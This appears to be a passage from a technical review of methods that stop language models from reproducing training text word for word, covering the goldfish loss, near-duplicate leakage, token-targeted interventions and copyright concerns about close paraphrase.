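In a stress test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeated 100 times. The model memorised 84 of the articles with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. They also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. When they dropped one token in three or four from the loss, the model's output overlapped with those passages to a degree mostly in the same range as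 that of a model that had never seen them. With one in four dropped, the output first departed from the original at a dropped token for 81 per cent of the passages.

Training has to drop the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model eventually learns all of them. Hans and colleagues compute a hash, a fixed pseudo-random number, from the 13 preceding tokens and use it to decide whether to drop the next one. A shorter window would stop the model from learning common phrases. With 7 tokens, for example, it might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

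The main drawback is that training needs more text. A model that drops one token in four needs 26.7 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 20 billion. Benchmark results were otherwise about the same. The protection is weaker against someone who searches for the missing words. A beam search with 30 candidates still failed when training had dropped one token in three, but it recovered more text when training had dropped fewer tokens.

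### Larger models and near-duplicates

Later experiments extended these results to much larger models. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), dropping half the tokens reduced exact copying to about the level of unseen text in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger model copied slightly more as training continued, probably because it had memorised some of the dropped tokens in its original pretraining. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) dropped only 2 per cent. After 128 repetitions, an 8-billion-parameter model had ROUGE-L scores below 0.4 on continuations of 500 tokens, compared with above 0.95 for most passages after ordinary training.

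*Apertus* (2025) used the goldfish loss in full-scale pretraining of an open Swiss language model and inserted Project Gutenberg books into the training data to test for verbatim copying. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions both had an average ROUGE-L score of about 0.18 on these books, the same as on books they had not seen. Repeating a book up to 128 times made no real difference.

Still, 22 of the 10,672 test passages scored at least 0.7, all from famous texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The training data contained many slightly different versions of these texts. Apertus computes its hash from 50 tokens, and the inserted books have a line break about every 21 tokens, so a version with different line breaks produces different hashes and leaves different tokens out of the loss. Together, the versions train the model on the whole text. The quotations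 memorized here were mostly ones that users might want, but the model could learn to copy a copyrighted bestseller in the same way if many websites quote it.

Deleting every exact copy of a text doesn't guarantee protection either. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised, many of them from software licences, and removed every exact occurrence from the training data. A new model trained on the remaining data could still complete a significant share of them word for word, probably because it had learned them from near-copies and standard wording.

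### No direct ranking of the methods

Chen and colleagues did not compare ParaPO with Kassem's method or the goldfish loss, and the published scores are not directly comparable. Chen's web test and Kassem's data come from the same extraction benchmark, but Kassem trained on most of it and ParaPO on none of it. The models and the thresholds for counting a copy also differ. The goldfish loss is applied before a model has memorised anything, while the other two methods try to correct a finished model.

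None of these experiments separates the effect of scoring complete outputs from the effect of training on the model's own text. A more useful comparison would do this by holding the model and the passages fixed and varying one thing at a time. It could apply NPO, ParaPO and a reward for dissimilarity to the same memorised passages, then test all three on new passages and on requested quotations.

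### Tokens that matter more than others

Although nearly any token can interrupt a copy, some are better choices. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

$$\omega_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models assign high probability to "is", so $\omega_t$ is near zero there. Only a model trained on the sentence many times assigns high probability to the digits, so $\omega_t$ is high for them. Dropping a digit from the loss would therefore do much more to prevent copying than dropping "is". Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top 10 per cent of positions accounted for between 30 and 89 per cent of the total positive difference.

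The method uses these values to find patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany memorised text. During generation, it adjusts that activity only where such a pattern is strong. The method suppressed copying about as well as strong alternatives and needed a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of methods that retrain the model. A high value can also reflect something the model has legitimately learned, so it does not prove that a token belongs to a copy.

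*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) also intervenes at selected tokens, but by training the model further. This training changes the model's probabilities at chosen points in a memorised passage so that the model can no longer reproduce the exact text, and is meant to preserve its understanding of the content.

### Similarity that survives a change of wording

A model can stop copying training text word for word and still reproduce much of its content. When Chen and colleagues tested Tulu 3 on story prompts, ParaPO lowered the share of stories that reused more than four of the source's events from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, but the share that reused more than two characters rose from 5.9 to 6.4 per cent. In the goldfish stress test, exact copying fell to zero, but the continuations still had a BERTScore of 75 per cent against the originals, compared with 97 per cent after ordinary training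 and 5 per cent for a model that had not trained on the articles.

This matters for copyright, which can protect more than exact wording. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) examined NPO under EU law. Exact matches disappeared, but the output remained highly similar to the original stories on some measures, particularly in its characters and world-building. EU law can permit a quotation that is proportionate and names its source. Replacing quotations with close imitations might therefore remove that defence while leaving the similarity that caused the legal problem.
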